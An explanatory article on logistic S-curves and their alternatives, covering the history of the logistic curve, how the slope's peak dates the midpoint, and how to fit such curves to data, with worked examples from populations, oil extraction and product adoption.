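# Fitting logistic S-curves to trends and forecasting peaks from their slope

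## The logistic curve and what its slope tells

A logistic curve is an S-shaped curve describing a quantity that grows slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it levels off at a ceiling. Demographers fit it to populations, epidemiologists to the running total of infections, market researchers to the spread of new products, and petroleum geologists to the oil a country has extracted so far. Some analysts now fit it to measures of AI capability. The curve appeals to forecasters because three numbers determine all of it, so a fit to past data predicts both the ceiling and the date of fastest growth.

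That date comes from the slope of the curve, which is the amount added per unit of time. The slope of a logistic curve, plotted against time, is bell-shaped and peaks when the quantity reaches half its ceiling.

### The equation and its solution

The curve follows from a rule that gives the speed of growth at every size:

dN/dt = rN(1 - N/K)

Here N is the size at time t, dN/dt is the slope, and K is the ceiling. The growth constant r is the proportional growth rate at the start, before growth slows.

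The factor rN makes growth proportional to current size. Twice as many people have twice as many children, and twice as many carriers infect twice as many others. The factor (1 - N/K) is the share of the ceiling K still unused. It is close to 1 while N is small, one half when N is half of K, and zero at the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021), a study of why forecasts from S-curves go wrong, calls it the damping term. While N is tiny, damping has little effect and the equation is approximately dN/dt = rN, so every logistic curve begins with nearly exponential growth at rate r.

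Dividing both sides by N gives the proportional growth rate, r(1 - N/K), which falls linearly from r at N = 0 to zero at N = K. The British statistician Udny Yule called this linear fall the fundamental property of the curve in a 1925 address, which *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints at length. It is a strong assumption, because many processes run into limits without their growth rate falling in a straight line.

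To solve the equation, one collects the terms in N on one side and integrates. The result is

ln(N / (K - N)) = r(t - t0)

so the ratio of the size reached to the room left grows exponentially, at the constant rate r, from beginning to end. Rearranging for N gives the logistic curve itself:

N(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

The constant t0 comes from the integration. It is the date at which N equals K - N, when the curve is at half its ceiling. This midpoint is also called the inflection point because the curve stops bending upwards there and starts bending downwards.

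The size at time zero, N0, can replace t0 as the third number, because t0 = ln(K/N0 - 1)/r. SOWISO's university course page *Logistic growth* points out that the time to the midpoint depends only on r and the share of the ceiling already reached at the start. Growth that starts at 20% of its ceiling reaches the midpoint after ln(4)/r, or 1.39/r, whether the ceiling is a thousand or a billion. But a forecaster who knows N0 and r exactly still needs K to date the peak. When N0 is small compared with K, doubling K delays the midpoint by about 0.69/r, the doubling time of early growth.

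### Where the curve came from

The logistic curve originated in the study of population growth. Thomas Malthus had argued that an unchecked population grows in geometric progression, and the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet knew that extending such growth indefinitely leads to impossible numbers. Quetelet asked a pupil, the mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, to look into the problem (Cramer, 2003, *The origins and development of the logit model*). Verhulst published three papers on it between 1838 and 1847. He took exponential growth and subtracted a term for the increasing resistance a growing population meets. He chose the simplest such term, proportional to the square of the population, and noted in his 1845 paper that infinitely many other assumptions were possible. In the same paper he named the curve "logistic", without explaining the word.

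Verhulst's work then went unnoticed for decades. In 1920 Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University derived the same equation without knowing of his work. They reasoned that a population in a limited area should grow in proportion to both its current size and the area's unused capacity to support more people. They also noticed that chemists used the same equation for autocatalytic reactions, in which the product speeds up its own formation while the raw material runs down. Yule's address revived Verhulst's name for the curve. The curve that Pearl and Reed fitted to American censuses from 1790 to 1910 had a ceiling of 197.27 million people and a growth constant of about 0.031 a year, according to *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940).

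Pearl and Reed wrote that a formula that reproduces past counts does not by itself reveal the law that produced them, a point later users of the curve often overlooked. They wanted a curve that followed from a hypothesis about growth, and only then checked whether it matched the censuses.

### The bell and its landmarks

Multiplying out the equation gives the slope as rN - rN²/K. Plotted against N, this is a parabola that equals zero at N = 0 and N = K, so its top lies halfway between, at N = K/2. Substituting N = K/2 gives a maximum slope of r × K/2 × 1/2 = rK/4. The logistic curve reaches K/2 at t0, so that is when its slope peaks.

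The logistic curve is symmetrical about its midpoint. At any interval after the midpoint, the total is as far below the ceiling as it was above zero at the same interval before. The slope, which traces a bell, therefore falls at the same pace as it rose. Yule called this symmetry a limitation on the generality of the curve and thought that only experience could show how closely real growth follows it. Some other S-shaped curves are asymmetrical.

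The rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes 4.39/r. The ratio N/(K - N) is 1/9 at 10% and 9 at 90%, so by the logarithmic form of the solution, the curve reaches these levels ln(9)/r, or 2.20/r, before and after the midpoint. The rise from 25% to 75% takes 2.20/r, and the rise from 1% to 99% takes about 9.2/r. With Pearl and Reed's growth constant, the American population would need some 140 years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

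One more landmark comes before the peak. The acceleration is the rate at which the slope itself changes:

d²N/dt² = r²N(1 - N/K)(1 - 2N/K)

The slope's rate of change is positive before the midpoint, zero there and negative afterwards. Setting its derivative to zero puts its maximum at N/K = (3 - √3)/6, or about 21% of the ceiling. The curve reaches this point ln(2 + √3)/r, or about 1.32/r, before the midpoint. The slope is then exactly two thirds of its peak, and it keeps rising until the midpoint, but by less each year. Oil & Gas Journal's *Learn strengths, weaknesses to understand Hubbert curve* (2000) uses this to forecast the peak of output that is still rising. The forecast peak is 1.5 times the output in the year when output rose fastest, and it comes 1.32/r after that year.

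The mirror image of this point is at 79% of the ceiling, where the slope falls fastest. Because the curve never quite reaches its ceiling, Mischan, Pinho and Carvalho, in *Determination of a point sufficiently close to the asymptote*, looked for a date at which growth is over for practical purposes. They went one derivative further and chose the point after which the deceleration levels off towards zero, at 91% of the ceiling. They applied this to the body weight of cattle.

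### A running example

For example, a hypothetical quantity could have a ceiling of K = 1,000, a growth constant of r = 0.4 per year and a midpoint at t0 = year 10.

| Year | Total N | Slope (added per year) | Proportional growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 7.1 | 39.3 |
| 2 | 39 | 15.1 | 38.4 |
| 4 | 83 | 30.5 | 36.7 |
| 6 | 168 | 55.9 | 33.3 |
| 8 | 310 | 85.6 | 27.6 |
| 10 | 500 | 100.0 | 20.0 |
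| 12 | 690 | 85.6 | 12.4 |
| 14 | 832 | 55.9 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 917 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| 18 | 961 | 15.1 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 982 | 7.1 | 0.7 |

The slope peaks at 0.4 × 1,000 / 4 = 100 a year. The rise from 100 to 900 takes 11 years, from about year 4.5 to year 15.5. Acceleration is greatest 3.3 years before the midpoint, at year 6.7, when the total is 211 and the slope is 67 a year.

The slopes and percentages are instantaneous rates. Early on, growth measured from one year to the next is higher than the instantaneous percentage, because each year's additions start contributing to growth before the year is over. For example, the total rises by 48% from year 0 to year 1.

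Early on, the logistic curve is close to a pure exponential with the same starting value and the same r, so early data reveal little about the ceiling. The exponential reaches 40 in year 2 and 89 in year 4, compared with 39 and 83 for the logistic curve. By year 10, the exponential has reached 982 and the logistic curve 500.

### Three things people call a slowdown

"Growth is slowing" can mean that the percentage rate is falling, that the amount added each year is falling, or that the total has almost stopped rising. On a logistic curve these happen at very different times.

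The percentage growth rate falls from the start. In the example, it falls from 39% to 37% over the first four years, a change that noisy data could easily hide, and then drops by nearly half between year 4 and year 10. The amount added each year rises from 7 to 100 over the first ten years and declines only after the midpoint. The total keeps rising. It almost doubles between year 10 and year 20, and looks flat only towards the end of that period.

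So in year 8 percentage growth has fallen from 39% to 28%, yet more is being added than ever before. A falling percentage therefore doesn't show that the slope has peaked. Yule noted that the percentage rate of a logistic curve "falls continuously from the start", and concluded that a population whose percentage growth is steadily rising cannot be following a simple logistic curve. It may be moving from a slower cycle of growth to a faster one, as when a farming country begins to industrialise.

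Even textbooks mix the meanings up. *Growth Models*, a chapter on business forecasting, opens with the remark that in logistic growth the amount of growth declines each period. Its own worked table shows otherwise. The table projects the share of American households with a television, assuming 9% in 1950, 85% in 1959 and a ceiling of 99%. Percentage growth on the logistic projection does fall every year, from 50% in 1951 to 23% in 1956. The amount added, however, climbs over the same years from 4.5 percentage points to 11.1, and turns down only in 1957, after the projection has passed half its ceiling. (Real households bought televisions much faster than this at the start: 23.5% had one by 1951, against 13.5% on the logistic projection.)

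### Totals and yearly flows

A flow series records amounts per period, such as barrels extracted per year, new cases per day, or units sold per quarter. Its running total is a cumulative series, and the differences between successive totals give back the flow series. If the cumulative series follows a logistic curve, the flow series follows the curve's slope and peaks when the cumulative total reaches half its final value. In oil forecasting, this bell-shaped slope is called the Hubbert curve, after the geologist M. King Hubbert.

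Once a flow has visibly peaked, its peak gives a quick estimate of the ceiling. Under the logistic assumption, half of the eventual total has been added by the peak, so the ceiling is twice the total at that point. In the example, a total of 500 units at the peak implies a ceiling of 1,000.

Yearly data blur the peak slightly. In the example, the total grows by 98.7 units both from year 9 to year 10 and from year 10 to year 11, so a yearly record shows two equal highest years and misses the momentary rate of 100.

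Confusing cumulative totals with yearly figures is a far more serious mistake, because the same fitted curve then leads to a very different forecast. Suppose the numbers in the table are a firm's total machine sales to date. Sales then peak at 100 a year in year 10 and fall to 7 a year by year 20. If the numbers are instead the firm's sales in each year, sales keep rising and level off near 1,000 machines a year, and only the yearly increase in sales peaks in year 10.

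## Choosing what to measure and which S-shaped curve to fit

### Reasons to expect a ceiling

Before fitting an S-curve, a forecaster needs a reason to think that growth will end. The usual reason is that the quantity drives its own growth but also depends on something that will run out. Infected people infect others until few susceptible people remain. Owners of a new gadget show it to friends until almost everyone who wants one has one. Sandberg and colleagues accept that such feedback and limits are often well understood, but see no reason to suppose that the underlying process is logistic.

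In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (2007), Theodore Modis, a forecasting consultant who estimated that he had made 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits in 22 years, sets out conditions for using the curve. There must be a "species" that can multiply and a "niche" of finite size, in which members of the species compete for a limited resource. The species can be a product, a technology or even a country, as long as it remains the same kind of thing throughout. Modis thinks the Soviet Union meets this condition better than the United States, because it began at a definite moment with a mix of peoples that changed little afterwards. The United States took 150 years to take shape and has never stopped absorbing newcomers.

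The finite niche is often the harder condition to meet. In *Human Population Dynamics Revisited with the Logistic Model*, Marchetti, Meyer and Ausubel (1996) argue that logistic curves suit most animal populations because their niches stay the same size. But people keep inventing technologies that enlarge theirs. Bacteria sometimes do this too, by producing an enzyme that breaks down a part of their broth they could not use before. When a niche grows, a new logistic curve starts from the old ceiling, or before the population has reached it.

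Modis also accepts that growth is probably logistic if the data fit a large section of an S-curve well, though he would be more confident if the forecaster could also identify a species and its niche. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, goes further and finds logistic growth wherever there is growth in competition. It allows "competition" to be interpreted so abstractly that almost anything meets the condition.

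Justifying a logistic forecast by its fit alone is circular, because the forecast assumes that the process is logistic and the only evidence for this is how well the same curve matched past data. Other S-curves may match the data equally well but level off at a different value. In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam, whom Sandberg and colleagues quote, simulated data from known processes and found that measures of fit gave inadequate guidance on which model was right. Modis's proviso that the data cover a large section of the curve helps, since rival curves have less room to diverge once most of the growth is over. By then, however, the slope has already peaked, so it is too late to forecast the peak.

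Even with a sound species and niche, Modis expects the niche to fill only under "natural circumstances", meaning the kinds of events that occurred during the period the data cover. When marketing managers asked him what would happen if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often competitors had done that before. They always answered "many times", so the data already reflected such launches. A nuclear war would fall outside natural circumstances. This working rule is sensible, but it makes the supposed law of growth hard to refute, because a forecaster can blame almost any failed forecast on a new kind of event.

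### The level or the running total

A forecaster who expects a ceiling must decide whether it applies to the quantity itself or to its running total. Modis sees no universal rule and decides by considering what fills the niche. Each sale of a new product uses up a buyer, so the ceiling applies to cumulative sales. This holds only for first purchases, because the running total never levels off if people replace worn-out machines. For the world's population or the internet, the number of people or users at any one time fills the niche, so the ceiling applies to that number. A running total of each year's population would keep growing as long as people existed.

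Companies are harder to classify. Modis fitted S-curves to Microsoft's inflation-adjusted quarterly revenue and to its cumulative total. Fitting quarterly revenue assumes that Microsoft is a permanent feature of the economy, so revenue rises to a plateau and stays there. Fitting cumulative revenue assumes that the company is a passing phenomenon, like a very long-lived product, so quarterly revenue follows a bell curve and eventually falls toward zero. Modis preferred the second forecast and thought that Microsoft was filling a niche that "could well be half full" in 2007.

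If the niche was half full, revenue was at its peak and should have begun to fall soon after 2007. Instead, it rose from $86.8 billion in 2014 to $245.1 billion in 2024, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Stock Price Prediction and Forecast* (2024). Inflation accounts for only a small part of that increase. The Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, reports that the segment that includes the Office software brought in $120.8 billion in fiscal 2025, which is more than the whole company's revenue in 2018.

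Modis had said that his forecast would hold unless Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. The move into cloud computing was arguably such a change. But a forecaster in 2007 could not have seen this in the revenue figures, and the choice between the two fits, one forecasting growth and the other decline, depended entirely on a judgement about the company's future.

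The starting level also matters, because a logistic curve rises from zero and many quantities do not. Life expectancy at birth in Norway was already about 45 years in the 1840s, so Marchetti and his co-authors subtracted 45 years and fitted the gain. Their fit gave a ceiling of 39 additional years, or 84 in all, and a midpoint in 1930, when life expectancy on the curve was 64.5 years and rising fastest. A logistic curve that rose from zero to the same ceiling would have had its midpoint at 42 years, a level Norwegians had passed before the data began, so the choice of starting level alone can move the peak by generations.

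### Market shares

With market shares, the forecaster knows in advance that the ceiling can't exceed 100%. John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric used this in a 1971 model of how a new technology replaces an old one. Peterka and Fleck (1978), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, set out its equations. If f is the new technology's share of the market, then

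df/dt = rf(1 - f)

which is the logistic equation with K = 1. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio of new to old, f/(1 - f), therefore forms a straight line against time. Two numbers determine the line: r and the date at which the share reaches one half.

Fisher and Pry described the speed of a substitution by its takeover time, the time the new product's share takes to go from 10% to 90%. They plotted 17 substitutions on one chart, with time in units of each one's takeover time, and the points fell close to a single line. The takeover time was 58 years for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber, 56 years for margarine replacing butter, and under nine years for detergents replacing soap in the United States. The main outliers came from synthetic rubber during the Second World War, when large efforts went into speeding up the change.

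Shares change more regularly than the sales behind them. Suppose sales of the old product grow at 2% a year and sales of the new one at 22%. The ratio of new to old then grows at 20% a year, and the new product's share follows an exact logistic curve with r = 0.2, although neither product is near a ceiling. A recession that cuts both products' sales by a fifth leaves the ratio unchanged. Václav Peterka based his economic explanation of the model on such differences in growth rates, which he traced to differences in profit. The share follows a smooth logistic curve only if the gap in profits stays roughly constant for a long time.

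In the same example, the new product's share rises fastest when it reaches 50%, but its sales are still growing at 22% a year at that point. The midpoint of a substitution therefore can't be used to forecast peak sales.

A market share can't exceed 100%, but it may never reach it. One of the 17 substitutions Fisher and Pry published in 1971 was plastic for metal in cars. They gave it a takeover time of 16 years and a midpoint in 1981, but cars are still mostly metal. A new technology may take over only part of a market, and its ceiling is then as unknown as any other. Sales of the old technology may also drop suddenly instead of tailing off along the expected curve. Dattée (2017) points to many substitutions where this happened and cumulative sales differed significantly from the forecasts as a result.

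The model also breaks down with more than two competitors, because a technology that is displacing one rival may already be losing ground to another. Cesare Marchetti adapted it to energy sources with a rule he called "first in - first out". The newest source rises along its straight line, the oldest declines along its own, and the source between them gets whatever is left. In the 1970s, he used American data from before 1940 to calculate oil's share of energy consumption up to 1970 to within one percent. The outcome was already known, but this is still a good result for a calculation with so few numbers.

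### Curves that peak before the halfway point

Outside market shares, the forecaster usually has to estimate the ceiling, and then the shape of the curve matters. Several other S-curves come from the same idea as the logistic, with a different rule for how growth slows. They peak at different fractions of the ceiling:

| Curve | Rule for the slope dN/dt | Share of ceiling at the peak | Ceiling if the total at the peak is 500 |
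|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | rN(1 - N/K) | 50% | 1,000 |
| Richards, a = 0.4 | rN(1 - (N/K)^a) | 43% | 1,160 |
| Gompertz | rN ln(K/N) | 37% | 1,359 |
| Bass, p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 | (p + qN/K)(K - N) | 46% | 1,086 |

As the last column shows, forecasters who agree that a flow has just peaked and on the total so far can still differ by more than a third on the final total.

The Gompertz curve is the main rival of the logistic. Benjamin Gompertz devised it in 1825 to describe how death rates rise with age, and biologists and economists later adopted it for growth. Its solution is

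N(t) = K exp(-exp(-r(t - t0)))

where t0 is again the date of the steepest slope. At that date N equals K/e, or about 37% of the ceiling. The constant r has a different meaning here. The proportional growth rate is r ln(K/N), which has no upper limit as N approaches zero, so r can't be the rate at the very start. It is the proportional growth rate at the peak, where ln(K/N) equals 1.

This curve rises quickly and levels off slowly. It takes 0.83/r to go from 10% of the ceiling to peak growth and 2.25/r to go from there to 90%, whereas the two stretches take equally long on a logistic curve. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to Gompertz growth will therefore expect it to end too soon. In *The Gompertz curve as a growth curve*, Winsor recommended the Gompertz for growth that turns at 35 to 40% of its total, but saw no reason to expect it to fit a wider range of data than any other three-constant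 S-curve.

The Richards curve adds a fourth number, the exponent a, which sets where the peak falls. Liu, Tang and Xiao (2015), in *Model Selection and Evaluation Based on Emerging Infectious Disease Data Sets*, give its rule alongside those of the logistic and the Gompertz. Setting the derivative of the slope with respect to N to zero gives a peak at

N/K = (1 + a)^(-1/a)

When a = 1, the curve is the logistic and the peak comes at 50%. The peak moves down towards the Gompertz value of 37% as a shrinks towards zero, and comes at 58% when a = 2. The forecaster can therefore estimate the peak's position from the data instead of assuming it, but data that stop before the peak contain little information about it. *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution* (Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller, 1981) also lets the peak's position vary, by allowing the strength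 of imitation among buyers to change as one technology replaces another.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass started from the behaviour of buyers. In his 1969 model, the people who have not yet bought a product do so at a rate with two parts. One part, p, is constant and stands for influences such as advertising. The other, qN/K, grows with the share of the market that has already bought, and stands for imitation. Multiplying the sum of the two by the number of remaining buyers, K - N, gives sales per year. Sales peak when the share of the market reached is

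N/K = (q - p)/2q

and this happens at a time after launch of

ln(q/p)/(p + q)

For p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, values that marketers often quote as averages across products, q/p is 12.7 and its logarithm is 2.54. Dividing that by p + q, which is 0.41, gives a peak 6.2 years after launch. By then 0.35/0.76, or 46%, of the market has bought. Sales start at 3% of the market a year and reach 11% a year at the peak. If p is larger than q, sales are highest on the first day and decline from there, so there is no later peak to forecast.

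The ceiling does not appear in the formula for the peak time, so a forecaster can borrow p and q from similar products and date the peak before any sales. The accuracy of that date depends on the borrowed values. With p = 0.01 instead of 0.03, the peak comes after 9.3 years. The value of p also depends on the assumed ceiling K, because sales at launch equal pK. For given launch sales, a market three times as large means a p one third the size and a later peak.

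The Bass curve is a logistic curve with its lower end cut off. Adding K × p/q to N gives a logistic curve with growth constant p + q and a ceiling of K(1 + p/q). Because the lower end is missing, sales peak a little before half the market has bought, and they can begin without any earlier buyers to imitate. As p approaches zero, the Bass curve approaches an ordinary logistic curve with r = q.

The subject matter seldom determines which curve to use. According to Rządkowski (2024), in *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function*, a review by Vijay Mahajan, Eitan Muller and Bass lists both the Bass and Gompertz curves for consumer durables and agricultural innovations, and both the Bass and logistic curves for industrial innovations. Often, several curves also fit the data well. Liu and colleagues generated forty points from a Richards curve with a = 0.4, running from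 5% of the ceiling to near the top, and the other curves they tried also fitted well. Statisticians have devised tests for such cases, including one by Franses (1994) in *A method to select between Gompertz and logistic trend curves*. According to the introduction to Peterka and Fleck, forecasters commonly use the logistic because it is simple and real data are too grainy to tell the curves apart.

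Simplicity is a fair reason to try the logistic first, but it is not evidence that growth will peak at 50% of the ceiling. A careful forecaster would also fit at least the Gompertz curve and treat the gap between the two fitted ceilings as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

### Growth in waves

All these curves have a single peak. For growth that slows and then picks up again, forecasters add logistic curves together. Meyer (1994), in *Bi-logistic growth*, introduced a model with two phases, which may overlap or follow one another:

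N(t) = K1 / (1 + exp(-r1(t - t1))) + K2 / (1 + exp(-r2(t - t2)))

Each of the two phases has its own ceiling, growth constant and midpoint, so the fit has six numbers to adjust. Meyer and colleagues at Rockefeller University later released Loglet Lab, a program that splits a series into any number of such phases. Others have applied the idea to SARS outbreaks and to coal and gas extraction.

Populations offer some of the clearest examples of successive S-curves. Marchetti and colleagues fitted England's population from 1541 to 1975 with two waves. The first levelled off at 5 million, the most that medieval technology could support, and the second added 48 million, with its midpoint in 1892. For Japan they used a base of 5 million people, a slow wave of 28 million and a much faster one of 103 million centred on 1950. The fast wave began after the country opened to Western technology in the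 1860s. In both cases historians know the cause of the second wave from independent evidence, so there is a reason to include it beyond improving the fit.

Meyer and Ausubel (1999), in *Carrying capacity*, modeled the same two countries with a single logistic equation whose ceiling, K, rises along its own S-curve as new technologies spread and raise the limit. This is closer to the explanation in terms of invention, but forecasters still have the same problem, because the data must show the ceiling rising before anyone can estimate how far it will rise.

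Adding a wave can never make the best fit to past data worse, because setting the new wave's ceiling to zero recovers the old fit. In practice it nearly always improves the fit, since three more parameters let the curve match some of the remaining bumps. The improvement provides very little information about waves that have not begun.

Suppose the quantity in the running example, with a ceiling of 1,000 and a midpoint in year 10, has a second wave of the same size and speed with its midpoint in year 25. In year 10 the second wave contributes about 2 units to a total of 502. Even in year 14 it contributes only 12 out of 844, which ordinary noise would hide. A forecaster in year 14 would see a clear peak four years back, fit a single curve very well and forecast a ceiling of about 1,000. The real ceiling is 2,000, and the yearly additions will climb back to 100 in year 25. Once the second wave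 is visible, a two-wave fit will describe the data well, but it will imply that growth ends with the second wave.

Several logistic waves can closely fit data that came from a single process. Rządkowski took an exact Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100,000 and matched it with the sum of three logistic curves. The sum stayed within 525 of the original curve and accounted for 99.9985% of the variation. One of the three waves was negative. Rządkowski suggests reading it as competitors holding back a new product, and the third wave as a boost once their influence fades. But the data came from one equation with no competitors in it. This example shows how easily an analyst can find an explanation for waves that only the fitting method produced.

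Marchetti and colleagues had this problem with the United States. "Abandoning restraint", as they put it, they fitted its population with four overlapping waves tied to long periods of economic expansion. The fit was reasonable, but other combinations fitted equally well, and they couldn't use any of them to predict what would come next. To get a forecast, they drew one more logistic curve through the midpoints of the four waves. It levelled off at around 390 million people in about 2100, a figure they thought plausible, though they called the exercise "acrobatic". That ceiling was roughly twice the one Pearl and Reed had calculated from the censuses up to 1910.

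## Fitting the curve to data

Fitting a logistic curve means choosing K, r and t0 so that the curve matches the data as closely as possible. If the data follow a logistic curve exactly, all the usual methods recover the same three values. Real data contain errors, so the methods give different estimates, because each suits a different kind of error.

The table below repeats the running example (K = 1,000, r = 0.4, t0 = 10) with an error of about three units in each year's addition. The record stops in year 12, shortly after the peak. The last two columns show the calculations for the first two methods.

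| Year | Added | Total N | ln(N/(1,000 - N)) | Added / new total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 18 | -4.00 | |
| 1 | 12 | 30 | -3.48 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 10 | 40 | -3.18 | 0.250 |
| 3 | 21 | 61 | -2.73 | 0.344 |
| 4 | 23 | 84 | -2.39 | 0.274 |
| 5 | 39 | 123 | -1.96 | 0.317 |
| 6 | 46 | 169 | -1.59 | 0.272 |
| 7 | 61 | 230 | -1.21 | 0.265 |
| 8 | 82 | 312 | -0.79 | 0.263 |
| 9 | 94 | 406 | -0.38 | 0.232 |
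| 10 | 95 | 501 | 0.00 | 0.190 |
| 11 | 102 | 603 | 0.42 | 0.169 |
| 12 | 88 | 691 | 0.80 | 0.127 |

### The logit transform, for a known ceiling

The solution of the logistic equation can be written as ln(N/(K - N)) = r(t - t0), which is linear in time. A forecaster who knows K can compute the left-hand side, called the logit, for each observation and fit a line to the results by ordinary regression.

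In the example, the 13 logits average -1.576 and the dates average year 6. Multiplying each logit by its date minus 6 and adding the products gives 72.0. The squared differences between the dates and year 6 add up to 182, so the slope of the line is r = 72.0/182 = 0.396. The line crosses zero 1.576/0.396 = 3.98 years after year 6, so t0 = 9.98. Both values are very close to the true ones.

This worked because the assumed ceiling was right. With a ceiling of 800, the same data give r = 0.446 and a midpoint at year 8.7. With 1,500, they give r = 0.356 and a midpoint at year 12.0. All three lines account for more than 99% of the variation in the logits, so a close fit doesn't prove that the ceiling is right. The last points give a slight clue, because they bend upwards if the ceiling is too low and sag if it is too high. A ceiling below the latest observation is impossible because it would require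 taking the logarithm of a negative number.

*Growth Models* fits an S-curve to the share of households with a DVD player in Fort Bend County, Texas. The share rose from 2.1% in 1996 to 47.2% in 2001, and the worksheet assumes a ceiling of 70%. The fitted line has r = 0.84 and crosses zero, the curve's midpoint, in 2000. Raising the ceiling to 100% lowers r to 0.75 and moves the midpoint about eleven months later. The chapter recommends trying several ceilings before settling on one.

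Regression on the logits assumes that they are all equally reliable. With a ceiling of 1000, an error of three units shifts the logit by 0.10 when the total is 30, but by only 0.012 when the total is 500. Equal errors in the logits therefore correspond to errors in N that are largest at the midpoint and shrink towards both ends, in proportion to the slope of the curve. This pattern would be right if each observation were early or late by about the same amount of time, but for most records the regression gives the small early totals too much influence.

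The method suits market shares, where 100% is often a defensible ceiling. Franses objects that elsewhere the ceiling is often what the forecaster wants to estimate. Some current software still leaves it to the user. Prophet, Facebook's forecasting program, extrapolates a linear trend by default. Nextjournal's *Facebook Prophet* shows how to switch to a logistic trend, for which the user must enter a ceiling for every date, past and future. The ceiling may rise if the market is growing. The demonstration, on visits to a Wikipedia page, assumes a value. The height at which Prophet's logistic forecast levels off is therefore the one the user entered. The energy-planning program LEAP also still uses linear regression for its logistic function, which makes only an approximate fit, according to SEI's *LogisticForecast*.

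### Hubbert linearisation, for an unknown ceiling

Another method also finds the ceiling, K. It uses the fact that the proportional growth rate, r(1 - N/K), falls in a straight line as the running total, N, rises. In a cumulative series this rate is the flow divided by the running total, so plotting that ratio against the running total gives a line that starts at r and reaches zero at K.

Hubbert set out this relationship for oil in 1982. He put the running total on the horizontal axis instead of time because the total moves between two finite limits, whereas output reaches its end only after infinite time. According to a review by the UK Energy Research Centre (2009), the petroleum geologist Kenneth Deffeyes popularised the plot in 2003, and it became known as Hubbert linearisation.

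Yearly records need a small adjustment because a year's addition measures growth over the whole year, not the slope at one moment. For a logistic series, plotting the year's addition divided by the year-end total against the total at the start of the year gives an exact straight line. This line still reaches zero at K, but it starts at 1 - exp(-r). The difference matters for fast growth like that in the example, but is trivial for oil growing at 5% a year.

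The point for year 9, for instance, has a height of 94/406 = 0.232 and lies above a total of 312. A regression line through the eight points from year 5 to year 12 starts at 0.3300 and falls by 0.0003316 per unit. From these two numbers:

- K = 0.3300/0.0003316 = 995
- r = -ln(1 - 0.3300) = 0.400
- t0 = 9.96, the date when the total passes half of 995, found by interpolating between 406 in year 9 and 501 in year 10

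The closeness is partly luck. The regression's standard error for the ceiling is about 50 units, so an estimate of 950 or 1,050 would not have been surprising. Adding the four earlier points changes the estimate to 988. Fitting only the first six points would have given 538.

The early points are erratic because the total in the denominator is still small. An error of three units in the year's addition changes the ratio by about 0.06 in year 1 but by only 0.004 in year 12, so the ratios jump from 0.40 to 0.25 and back up to 0.34 before they settle. The UK Energy Research Centre found the same pattern in the American oil record, with wide scatter until cumulative output passed 50 billion barrels in the mid-1950s and an approximately straight line after that. The line implied an ultimate total of about 260 billion barrels.

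That settling down is partly arithmetic, because dividing by an ever larger total flattens any irregularity in the flow, whether or not the flow follows a logistic curve. The running total also appears on both axes, so overestimating it moves a point right and down. This alone tends to produce a falling line. Suppose a mine produces 100 tonnes every year. After 10 years the ratio is 1/10 and the total is 1,000 tonnes, and after 20 years they are 1/20 and 2,000 tonnes. A line through these two points reaches zero at 3,000 tonnes, although there is no evidence of a ceiling in the production record.

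Oil & Gas Journal's *World's oil production peak reckoned in near future* addresses the suspicion that the choice of axes influences the answer. It replies that the graph is standard in population biology, and that choosing axes on which a formula becomes a straight line is simply a way to test the formula. That is a fair defence of the plot, but the test is weak. As the mine shows, points from a quite different process can also look fairly straight over a limited range.

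A forecaster who fits a straight line to this plot also accepts the rest of the logistic model. Claerbout and Muir (2008), in *Hubbert math*, show that the linear relationship, the differential equation, the S-curve and the bell are equivalent. They report the values Deffeyes got from the two ends of the line for world oil, which are 5.3% a year for r and two trillion barrels for K. The equation makes the decline after the peak symmetrical with the rise, but they see no real-world reason for output to fall at the same rate it rose.

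If growth follows a different S-curve, the line gives the wrong ceiling. On a Gompertz curve, the ratio is r ln(K/N), which falls steeply at first and then more gently as N grows. The tangent at peak flow reaches zero at 2/e, or about 74%, of the true ceiling. Tangents from earlier in the curve underestimate the ceiling by more.

Giraud, in *A note on Hubbert's hypotheses and techniques*, reports a similar shortfall even for what he calls a pure Hubbert curve. With a true total of 100, he obtained 75 from the first half and 60 from the first 30%. An exact logistic curve can't produce this result, because all its points lie on the line and fitting only some of them gives the same total. Something in the calculation must have departed from the logistic, and leaving the earliest output out of the running total would be enough to cause the shortfall. If the record in the example had started from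 zero in year 0, omitting the 18 units already there, the ratio in year 1 would have been 1.0 instead of 0.4. Anyone using the method should check that the running total goes back to the beginning.

Like the logit regression, this method makes an odd assumption about error. It treats all the ratios as equally reliable, which would be right only if errors in the yearly flow grew in proportion to the running total, even after the flow had begun to decline. The method is useful for a first estimate once the peak has passed, but it is not an independent check on a logistic curve fitted directly to the totals. As the UK Energy Research Centre points out, the two fits are in principle the same.

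### Nonlinear least squares

A computer can fit the S-curve without any rearrangement. Nonlinear least squares looks for the K, r and t0 that minimise

S = Σ (N_i - N(t_i))²

which is the sum of the squared gaps between each observed total N_i and the curve at that date. No formula gives the answer. The program begins with starting values, works out which small changes would reduce S, makes them, and repeats until S stops falling.

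With poor starting values, the program may stop far from the best fit. If the first guess puts the midpoint decades after the last observation, the curve is almost flat across the data, and small changes to the parameters hardly affect S. The two straight-line methods give good starting values, which in the example are already close to the best fit. Running the search from several starting points is also sensible, to check whether it ends in the same place.

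The forecaster can fit the S-curve to the totals or the bell curve to the flows. In principle the two fits should broadly agree, but the UK Energy Research Centre warns that they can differ significantly in practice. An error in one year's flow remains in every later total, so the errors in the totals are correlated and the S-curve fit looks more precise than it is.

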